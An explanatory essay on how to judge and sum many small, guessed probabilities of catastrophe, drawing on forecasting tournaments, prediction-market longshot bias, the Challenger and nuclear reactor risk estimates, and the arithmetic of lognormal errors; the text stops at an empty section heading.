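# Adding up many small, unreliable probabilities of catastrophe

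## The problem of many unlikely disasters with guessed probabilities

Most risk assessment starts from records of past events, such as how many houses burned down last year or how often a given valve sticks. Some possible disasters have no record, because they have never happened or could happen only once. Anyone deciding how much effort to spend on preventing such a disaster has to guess its probability, and the guess is usually small and very uncertain. It is easy to dismiss one such guess but harder to dismiss several hundred, because small probabilities add up, and it is not obvious whether the total means anything. The question involves forecasting, probability theory and decision theory.

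### Cooling matter to near absolute zero

XiXiDu (2014), in *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, listed four far-fetched scenarios with enormous stakes. In one, cooling something to near absolute zero destroys the world. The argument for taking this seriously is that nobody knows enough to give the scenario a probability of zero, that nobody can put it below 1% because humans get about 1% of everything wrong, and that anyone who calls it less likely than one in a million is probably very overconfident. XiXiDu was not recommending the argument, and suspected that it had something in common with the last scenario on the list, in which saying "abracadabra" brings bliss to an unimaginable number of simulated humanities.

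Physicists really have cooled a cubic metre of matter to a temperature that, as far as anyone knows, no cubic metre had ever reached before. CUORE, an underground detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, searches for a very rare radioactive decay that would show up as a tiny rise in temperature, so the detector has to be extremely cold. *The Coldest Cubic Meter in the Known Universe* (Ouellet, 2014) gives its operating temperature as about 10 millikelvin, a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Empty space is at 2.7 kelvin, and the Boomerang Nebula, the coldest natural object astronomers have found, is at about 1 kelvin.

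This takes away a common safety argument. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might produce black holes or other dangers, physicists could answer that nature runs similar collisions almost everywhere without the sky filling with explosions. Anders Sandberg, whose blog post *Cool risks outside the envelope of nature* is apparently the source of the example, pointed out that nobody can say this about CUORE. Matter might change phase below some temperature, or collapse into a black hole, or alien gods might get angry. Sandberg argued that such hypotheses are endless and that nobody can strictly rule them out.

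XiXiDu applies the 1% minimum to single, specific stories about what happens at 10 millikelvin, whereas Sandberg applied it to three broad answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens. The three answers are that aliens are out there after all, that intelligent life hardly ever arises, and that it arises and then reliably dies out. Each answer can have 1%, which leaves 97% to share out between them. Sandberg described the risk from cooling only as "not enormous". The minimum fails for specific stories because 101 rival stories at 1% each add up to more than 100%.

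The 1% figure is also wrong as a general rate of human error. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, collects error rates for trained people working under good conditions. Staff at German nuclear plants picked the wrong control 7 times in 8,058 operations, a little under one in 1,000. The lowest error rates were between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 for noticing a signal or carrying out an action, between one in 100 and one in 1,000 for diagnosis, and around one in 100 for decision-making, though the decision-making rate is based on only a few data points.

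A defender of the 1% minimum could reply that judging a hypothesis in physics is more like making a diagnosis than pressing a button. That seems fair to me, but the argument still fails.

An error rate measures how often people reach a wrong verdict over many tasks. Suppose a physicist's argument that the cooling experiment is safe has a 1% chance of containing a mistake. A mistake would invalidate the argument, but the cooling would probably still be harmless, because a flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger.

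Luke_A_Somers, commenting under XiXiDu's post, rejected the 1% minimum and gave two reasons for doubting the scenario. First, physicists had already made much colder matter in smaller lumps, so the deadly effect would have to exist and also depend on size, as a nuclear chain reaction does. Second, given a hundred theories as far-fetched as this one, Somers would be more confident that all of them are false than that any is true.

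### What the guesses add up to

If each of a hundred claims has a 1% chance of being true, on average one of them is true. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of true claims is 0.0001. The claims and the evidence are the same in both cases, but the first total would justify an emergency programme and the second perhaps very little. The table also shows the expected deaths from a single scenario that would kill all 7 billion people, the population figure Sandberg used.

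| Probability of each claim | Expected number true among 100 | Expected deaths from one claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 70 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 700,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 7 |

Somers's reply settles less than it seems to. If the hundred claims are independent, giving each a 1% probability implies a 63% chance that at least one is true, which contradicts Somers's judgement. But any probability below about 0.7% per claim is consistent with it. Someone can therefore agree with Somers and still give each claim a probability thousands of times higher than a person who says one in a million.

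A commenter under *Cool risks outside the envelope of nature* worked backwards from a total risk to the risk of a single experiment. The commenter guessed that a million small experiments that push beyond natural conditions in this way might together carry a risk of 0.1%, or one in a billion per experiment. (At 1% each, ten thousand of them would be deadly.) Even a one-in-a-billion risk, ten million times smaller than 1%, seemed to the commenter a sufficient reason not to run CUORE, though not a reason to spend much effort fighting the researchers.

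### Terms and units

A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks odds of four to one against rain are fair has a credence of 20% in rain. Calibration is how closely a person's credences match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on about 20 of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level.

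Noise is variation in estimates that does not come from differences in the evidence. A person who answers 1% on Monday and 3% on Thursday, having learned nothing in between, is giving noisy estimates. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, a sensible prior that a patient has it, before seeing their test result, is one in a thousand.

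The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* gives the example of a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50, and the expected value of declining is $0, so a person who cares only about the money should take the bet.

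Percentage points are a poor unit for very small probabilities. The gap between 1% and one in a million is less than one percentage point, but going from the first to the second divides the expected deaths in the table by 10,000. Manfred, another commenter under XiXiDu's post, suggested thinking in coin flips. One in 10,000 is about as likely as 13 or 14 heads in a row. On the same scale, 1% is between six and seven heads, and one in a million is about 20. Each further factor of ten adds a little over three heads.

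The other useful unit is odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. For tiny probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly the same. Odds are convenient because they can be updated on evidence by multiplication. If an observation is 100 times more likely when a claim is true than when it is false, it multiplies the odds by 100. Odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99, just over an even chance, while odds of 1 to 999,999 become 100 to 999,999, or about one in 10,000. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still reach very different conclusions because their priors differ.

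### Counted and guessed probabilities

These problems don't justify ignoring a probability just because it is small. Another commenter, iarwain1, imagined a stranger offering a cup of water that contains a home-made chemical. Two of the 10,000 people the stranger tested it on died gruesomely. Almost everyone would refuse the drink, and rightly, since the risk of death is about one in 5,000 and there is nothing to gain.

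That figure comes from a count, which also limits how wrong it can be. By the usual statistical standard (a 95% interval), two deaths in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 1,400, a range that spans a factor of nearly 30. In the same discussion, Jiro describes a case in which someone says that a substance kills everybody who takes it, and the listener is 99.998% sure that this person is lying. The remaining probability, 2 in 100,000, looks just as exact, but it isn't based on a count. Another listener might say 99% or 99.99999%, with no trial of the substance to support either number.

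The probability in the cooling claim is a guess, and the record of harmless runs does surprisingly little to improve it. *The CUORE cryostat* (2019) reports that the team cooled the detector to 8 millikelvin and could run it stably at 15. Ouellet listed four other detectors, each of 20 litres or more, already running below 100 millikelvin. None of the five ended the world, but even if each had a 45% chance of doing so, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of five harmless runs, and nobody would survive a harmful run to record it. Nearly all the confidence that cooling is safe has to come from physical theory and from the lack of any specific reason to expect harm.

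Here, a far-fetched hypothesis is a claim that has little direct evidence and whose estimated probability could be wrong by several factors of ten. XiXiDu noticed that informed people who have spent similar effort on such claims still disagree wildly about their probability, and that sceptics have to either refute a claim or accept its consequences, even though refuting it is close to impossible. An asteroid that astronomers have seen is not far-fetched in this sense, even if its chance of hitting the Earth is tiny.

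### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Pascal's wager, from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, shows how extreme stakes can dominate an expected value calculation. If God exists, wagering for God brings an infinite reward, and every other outcome has a finite value. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so wagering for God has the highest expected value however unlikely God's existence is. The familiar reply is that other possible gods would reward the opposite choice. Hájek and Jackson note that the argument does not need an infinite reward. Its audience is finite, so someone in it has the lowest positive credence in God, and a large enough finite reward would make the wager worthwhile even for that person.

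Pascal's mugging involves only finite stakes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for enormous numbers. With two arrows, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion. With three, the number is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, 7.6 trillion layers tall. The stranger's number has four. The threat is extremely improbable, but if a claim's prior probability depends on how long a description it needs, adding a few symbols lowers the prior only slightly while increasing the number of victims by a vastly larger factor. The stranger can therefore name a number large enough to outweigh whatever tiny probability the listener picks.

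People often call any small chance of a huge harm a Pascal's mugging. In the top-rated comment on XiXiDu's post, jimrandomh objected that this misses the point, which is that the stakes and the probability are tied together, so that no probability is low enough to dismiss the threat. The cooling scenario is not a mugging in this strict sense, because it can kill at most everyone alive. If its probability is below one in seven billion, the expected toll is less than one life. The maximum toll is much higher for those who count future generations. A low enough probability would justify dismissing the scenario, if anybody could defend one.

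Each guess on the list of several hundred disasters may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. How do these errors affect the total? Many of the scenarios also have an opposite, in which the same act prevents a catastrophe. For example, a very cold lump of copper might reveal physics that later saves everyone. Do these possible benefits cancel the risks? If any risk remains, how much should anyone give up to reduce it?

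## How accurate people's small probabilities are

Counting outcomes is a good way to check a forecaster's 10% estimates, but it works badly for very small probabilities, because nearly everything people call very unlikely fails to happen, whether or not their estimates were accurate.

### Why calibration below 1% is hard to test

Suppose a forecaster has called n separate events very unlikely, and none has happened. If each event really had probability p, the chance that none would happen was (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. Three hundred non-events therefore support "below 1%". Supporting "below one in a million" takes about three million, and a single occurrence among them would raise the bound to about one in 630,000.

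The events also have to be independent, so most datasets contain far fewer usable events than forecasts. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. These forecasts covered only 344 questions, and all the forecasts on a question depend on the same outcome. Even if all 344 questions had been about events that everybody thought nearly impossible, and none had happened, the upper bound on how often such events happen would still be 0.9%.

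In the range where Moore and colleagues could test them, the forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were about 3% overconfident, mostly in their most confident forecasts. Overconfidence at that end makes small probabilities too small. For example, someone who is 98% sure that a government won't fall gives its fall a 2% chance, but if people that sure are right only 95% of the time, the real figure is 5%. Training and teamwork together cut the overconfidence to 1%.

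The tournament's accuracy score, the Brier score, also barely distinguishes between tiny probabilities. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001 and one who said one in a million gets practically none. Saying 40% instead of 30% about an ordinary event that doesn't happen adds 0.07 to the penalty, which is 700 times as much. If the unlikely event does happen, the two forecasters' penalties are still close, at 0.98 and 1.00. A person can therefore have an excellent forecasting record and still have no idea whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

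Researchers can test people's small probabilities by asking about rare events with a known frequency. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the examples of deaths from lightning and from falling fridges. Researchers can ask the same question in several ways and see which brings people closest to the true rate. They can then move to questions where past data are less of a guide, such as how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now. Karger described early results, from a few hundred people, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Nobody yet knows how far such results apply to events that have never happened.

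### Percentages and odds

How a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then asked people from the same sample the questions again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It also asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million.

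It isn't clear which of the two changes lowered people's answers. Perhaps people link percentages with everyday uncertainty and "one in X" with lotteries, or perhaps the rare examples pulled their answers down. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed testing this by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group everyday examples as odds. In a later survey described by Karger, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents picked the lowest number still on it. They may have had no particular number in mind and meant only that the event was as unlikely as anything they had been shown. Someone thinking in whole percentages might mean much the same by an answer of 1%.

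The lower answers aren't obviously more accurate. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the risk of extinction from an asteroid alone at about one in a million per century, which is 15 times the survey's median for all causes together. Examples can also raise an estimate. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that a given American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million, then changed the guess to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the right answer at around one in 50,000, so the first guess was at least 20 times too low.

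Members of the public may be unusually easy to sway on such questions. An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among practised forecasters, who are used to handling probabilities. This is plausible, but as of 2024 the institute hadn't tested either group. An effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

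### Ignoring a risk until someone asks

People seem to make two opposite mistakes about tiny risks. According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but when asked to think about it, they treat its probability as much larger than it is. The post calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking the question disturbs the thing the researcher wants to measure.

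This is awkward for anyone compiling a list of possible disasters, because writing down a scenario and assigning it a number is a way of asking the question. Nearly everyone gives no weight to the idea that a very cold lump of copper might destroy the world until someone describes how it could happen. Then they have a concrete story in mind and have to put a number on it.

According to the post, some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%, a thousand times higher. Stan Pinsent, commenting under the post, objected that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the other way round, because hardly anyone ever thinks about events as rare as 0.000001%. If Pinsent is right, the correction would inflate numbers that are already too high.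 The institute planned to test whether good forecasters can rank very small probabilities consistently, and whether they can estimate them accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested whether serious forecasters with time to think and a reason to be careful would agree more closely. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. They forecast the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other sources, then argued in teams online, with cash prizes for the explanations their teammates found most useful.

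By the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The experts' median was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but six times theirs for extinction, the less likely event.

Individual answers varied widely around these medians. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

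Part of the scatter may come from the question's wording. Vasco Grilo noted in a comment on the institute's 2023 post that the question defined extinction as a population below 5,000, which means the death of 99.99994% of humanity. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were thinking of losses of 99% to 99.99%, which are probably much more likely.

Months of argument changed the forecasts little. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the medians more than halved in percentage points, but their ratio, which matters more for expected deaths, fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger warned against reading much into even this change, because news at the time could have caused it.

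Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought the stalemate made more sense if participants were looking for evidence for what they already believed, and did so more freely the less they had to fear being proved wrong. It would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends. In support of this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

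Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Karger pointed out that the true probability may not lie between the two medians. Both groups' estimates could be far too high or far too low.

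The institute later tried a more intensive version with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well by the end. They also named events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most informative of these events would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

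Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked about a broader set of disasters from AI over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. So someone who gives a very low probability for one period can still be concerned about the danger, and it would be a mistake to add up such probabilities without considering which periods they cover.

### What happened to the tournament's forecasts

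By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. None of them was about extinction, but several were about things the forecasters had called unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes that later happened, the first three of which are test scores.

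| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes were not independent, because anyone who misjudged how fast AI was improving in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong in the same direction. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would give a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. The table is evidence of one large mistake, made before ChatGPT existed, so it doesn't show that everything superforecasters call 2% likely is much more probable than that.

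Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to get much cheaper than it did. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024. Forecasters seem to have underestimated the chance of a break in one trend and overestimated it in others.

Superforecasters and experts had almost the same accuracy overall. Individually, neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or a rule that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is the same testing problem as before, since a rule that always predicts no disaster scores very well until one happens.

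Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with estimates of the various long-term risks, so it didn't show whose fears were justified. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that human-level AI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Long shots in prediction markets

Prediction markets offer far more cases than any tournament, though only for probabilities down to about 1%. On Kalshi, a US exchange, contracts trade at whole-cent prices from 1 to 99 cents and pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 5 cents is normally read as a 5% chance. If contracts bought at 5 cents pay out less than 5% of the time, buyers are overpaying for unlikely events. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias and first found it at racetracks. *Time-Varying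 Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites research by Ali on more than 20,000 horse races, in which bettors overestimated the chances of horses unlikely to win.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025, a third of them at 10 cents or less. Buyers at those prices lost more than 60% of their money on average, after fees. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss on 5-cent contracts would mean they paid out about 2% of the time.

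jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* analyzed 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025 and found a much smaller error. Contracts trading at 5 cents paid out 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost 16%. Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from what each analysis counted. Bürgi and colleagues took at most one price per contract per day and left out markets that reset every hour, so a rarely traded contract counts as much in their data as a heavily traded one. They also found some sign that the bias was weaker in 2025.

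Accuracy also depended on the direction of the bet. In jonbecker's data, buying "yes" at 1 cent lost 41% on average, which implies a payout rate of 0.59%, while buying "no" at 1 cent gained 23%, which implies a rate of 1.23%. Traders overestimated the chance that an unlikely event would happen and underestimated the chance that a nearly certain one would not. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found the same lean towards "yes" in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, in markets that mostly settled "no". Each entry on a list of possible disasters is an unlikely "yes", so people may overestimate its probability. But an engineer who relies on a safety system is counting on a nearly certain event, and may underestimate the chance that the system fails.

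Results are less consistent on Polymarket, a larger exchange, where they depend on the subject and on whether each market or each dollar counts equally. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades and calculated what buyers would have earned by holding every contract bought below 10 cents until it settled. Their figures imply that the average such contract cost about 1.2 cents and paid out about 0.96% of the time.

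| Return on contracts bought below 10 cents | Each market counts equally | Each dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | −6% | −19% |
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

Several of these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the overall loss per dollar runs from −47% to +8%, and the interval for sports is much wider. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related markets, such as those for all the candidates in one election, and counted each group once, long shots made a 4% profit. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier findings that the bias is reversed in some betting on American baseball and ice hockey. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling different subjects can hide large differences of this sort.

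A contract's price can also differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Charles Manski in which a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p². At 5 cents, that range is 0.25% to 9.75%. Some buyers may know that a long shot is a bad bet and enjoy it anyway, as people do with lottery tickets. Traders also have little incentive to correct an inflated price, because someone who thinks a 1-cent contract is worthless has to tie up 99 cents to earn 1 cent. Tying up money can't be the whole explanation, since Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses were no smaller in markets whose rules let traders tie up less. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the Kalshi pattern by assuming that traders disagree moderately and slightly overstate small probabilities.

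Together these studies are decent evidence that people overestimate chances of a few per cent, usually by a factor of between one and three. They can't show how accurate people are about chances of one in a million, which Kalshi's whole-cent prices can't express.

### Shuttles and reactors

Engineering has produced errors in the other direction, and some of them were much larger. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, NASA managers told the inquiry they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission of inquiry, found that the engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches.

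The flight record before the accident could not have settled the argument. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and by the 3/n rule this only shows that the risk per flight was below about 12%. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times before the programme ended in 2011, and two of those flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

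The engineers had better information, but also less reason to want a low number. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals that failed, had warned six months before the launch that the seals could cause a disaster. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. People who have to justify going ahead are in a very different position from people answering a survey about the end of the world.

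Nuclear power provides a second comparison between prediction and outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Power reactors around the world have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate about one core should have melted. Five cores melted in the three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and counting smaller partial melts would raise the total.

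This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. If one accident was expected, there was still about an 8% chance of three or more. The study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one such accident in somewhat more than 4,000 reactor-years. The study implied about 0.2 accidents over that period, which means the chance of at least one was roughly one in five. Fukushima shows a more specific way to underestimate risk, which is to treat failures as independent when they can share a cause. A single tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors, so anyone who had assumed independence would have put the chance of losing all three far too low.

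### When guesses run high and when they run low

People tend to overestimate small probabilities when they are asked about a specific, dramatic event, have no stake in it, have no rare events to compare it with, and must answer with a percentage. Traders' preference for "yes" contracts also tends to push market prices too high, and splitting one risk into several named parts can raise the total further. People tend to underestimate small probabilities when nobody has raised the possibility, when they want to go ahead with a risky plan, when they treat linked failures as independent, or when a trend they expected to continue breaks. Confident forecasters also tend to set their smallest probabilities slightly too low.

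Someone listing hundreds of far-fetched disasters is mostly in the first situation, so the entries are probably too high, though by how much is less clear. The largest overestimate among the market results above is a factor of between three and four, for cheap finance contracts on Polymarket when each dollar counts equally. The shuttle managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500. The survey's two answers differ by a factor of 750,000, and we can't tell which was wrong. At least one must have been off by a factor of about 870 or more, because both are off by that much even if the truth lies midway between them in ratio terms.

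If one person estimates every probability on a list, the errors are likely to be in the same direction, so a longer list does not make them cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

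## What happens when small estimates are added, multiplied or averaged

If estimates are all too high or all too low, their total will be inaccurate. The total can also be inaccurate when errors are as likely to be high as low, or because of how the list divides up the danger, even if every estimate looks reasonable by itself.

### Adding up separate risks

The chance that at least one item on a list happens depends on how the items are related. If no two of them can both happen, that chance is the sum of their probabilities. If they are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that none happens is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the chance that at least one happens is 1 minus that product. If the relationship is unknown, the sum is still an upper limit, and the largest single probability is a lower limit.

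| Chance that at least one of 100 claims is true | Each claim at 1 in 100 | Each claim at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can be true | 100% | 0.01% |
| Independent | 63% | 0.01% |
| All true or all false together | 1% | 0.0001% |

The expected number of true claims is the same in every row of a column. Only the chance of at least one changes.

For claims at one in a million, the total probability is hardly affected by whether they are independent or mutually exclusive. The totals differ only because independent claims can come true together, which is very rare when the total is small. Even if many small independent risks add up to 10%, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. The case in the bottom row is more worrying. A hundred scenarios in which very cold matter turns deadly may all depend on the same unknown physics. If so, they are one risk, and adding them up could overstate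 the danger as much as a hundredfold.

For human extinction, the calculation also depends on what each entry means, because humanity can only die out once. If an entry is the chance that its scenario will be the one that kills everybody, the entries exclude each other. Their sum then can't exceed 100%, so 300 of them can't all be 1%. If an entry is the chance that its scenario would kill everybody provided nothing else did so first, the product rule is better, and 300 entries at 1% give a 95% chance of extinction. That is possible, but few people who give each of 300 scenarios a 1% chance believe extinction is that likely.

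### Why random errors don't cancel in a sum

On a long list of small probabilities, the guesses that are too high can add much more to the total than the guesses that are too low take away. Suppose two claims each have a true probability of one in a million, and someone guesses ten times too high for one and ten times too low for the other. The guesses, 10 in a million and 0.1 in a million, add up to 10.1 in a million, but the true total is 2 in a million. The high guess added 9 in a million, while the low guess removed only 0.9 in a million. An underestimate can never remove more than the true probability, because a probability can't be below zero, but an overestimate can add thousands of times that amount.

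The usual model for errors of this kind is the lognormal distribution. Each guess equals the truth multiplied by e^(sz), where z is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s is the standard deviation of the errors in natural logarithms. Half the guesses are too high and half too low, and about two thirds are within a factor of e^s of the truth. A typical error of a factor of ten therefore means s = ln 10, or about 2.3.

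The average error in the sum depends on the average of e^(sz). The bell curve weights each z in proportion to e^(−z²/2), so multiplying e^(sz) by this weight gives an exponent of sz − z²/2, which equals s²/2 − (z − s)²/2. The second term gives the same bell curve shifted by s, which still adds up to 1, so the average is e^(s²/2). On average, the guessed total is too high by that factor.

| Typical error in each guess | s | Expected total is too high by a factor of |
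|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.3 | 14 |
| Factor of 100 | 4.6 | 40,000 |

The last figure includes guesses above 100%, which are impossible for a probability. For claims whose true probability is one in a million, capping the guesses at 100% lowers the figure from 40,000 to about 3,500. A hundred such claims have a true total of one in 10,000, but the capped guesses still add up to about 35% on average.

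Adding more entries to the list makes the total more stable but no more accurate, because the average guess settles at an inflated value. Most of the excess comes from a few entries. In a typical list of a hundred one-in-a-million claims with errors of a factor of 100, the largest guess alone is about 8%, roughly 800 times the true total for the whole list, which is one reason to distrust the most alarming item on any list.

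### When the total is too low instead

The same arithmetic can also make a total too low. Suppose an engineer estimates that two new types of valve each fail about once in a million uses, but one actually fails ten times in a million uses and the other once in ten million. The engineer's total is 2 in a million, about a fifth of the true total of 10.1 in a million.

Here the guess is a median, so the true probability is as likely to be above it as below. If the true probability is lognormally distributed around the guess, its average is e^(s²/2) times the guess, where s is the standard deviation of its natural log. When one standard deviation is a factor of ten, a list of such guesses adds up to about a fourteenth of the real risk, because most failures come from the few valves that are much worse than expected.

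The person with noisy guesses and the engineer could both say "I might be out by a factor of ten either way", so you need to know where the scatter comes from to tell whether the total is too high or too low. If the same person gives very different answers on different days, or people with the same evidence disagree widely, the guesses contain a lot of noise, and their sum is probably too high. The superforecasters' estimates for extinction from AI still varied enormously after months of discussion, which looks much more like noise than like differences in evidence.

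The total is too low only if the person has used the evidence well enough that about half the claims they call one in a million are more likely than that and half are less likely. They must also be giving the middle of the range they have in mind. Someone who gives the odds at which they would bet either way has already allowed for the worse possibilities, so raising that number would count them twice.

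One test is to add up a person's guesses for rare events with known frequencies and compare the total with the true one. A number someone makes up in a few seconds, for a scenario they have just heard of, is unlikely to be a carefully considered median of a range. The total of several hundred such numbers is much more likely to be too high.

### Errors that all the estimates share

If every guess is too high or too low by the same factor, the total is wrong by that factor too, and averaging the guesses won't reveal the error. The survey that asked for percentages and then for odds suggests that the format of the question can cause this kind of error. When someone writes a whole list in percentages, any distortion from that format affects every entry. Asking more people helps only if their errors differ.

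The way people come up with scenarios is another shared cause of error, because every disaster on a list is one that somebody was able to imagine. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated how often some causes of death occur and underestimated others that are just as common. It traced the errors partly to how memorable and easy to imagine each cause was. People couldn't correct for this even when the researchers told them to.

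### Splitting a risk into named parts

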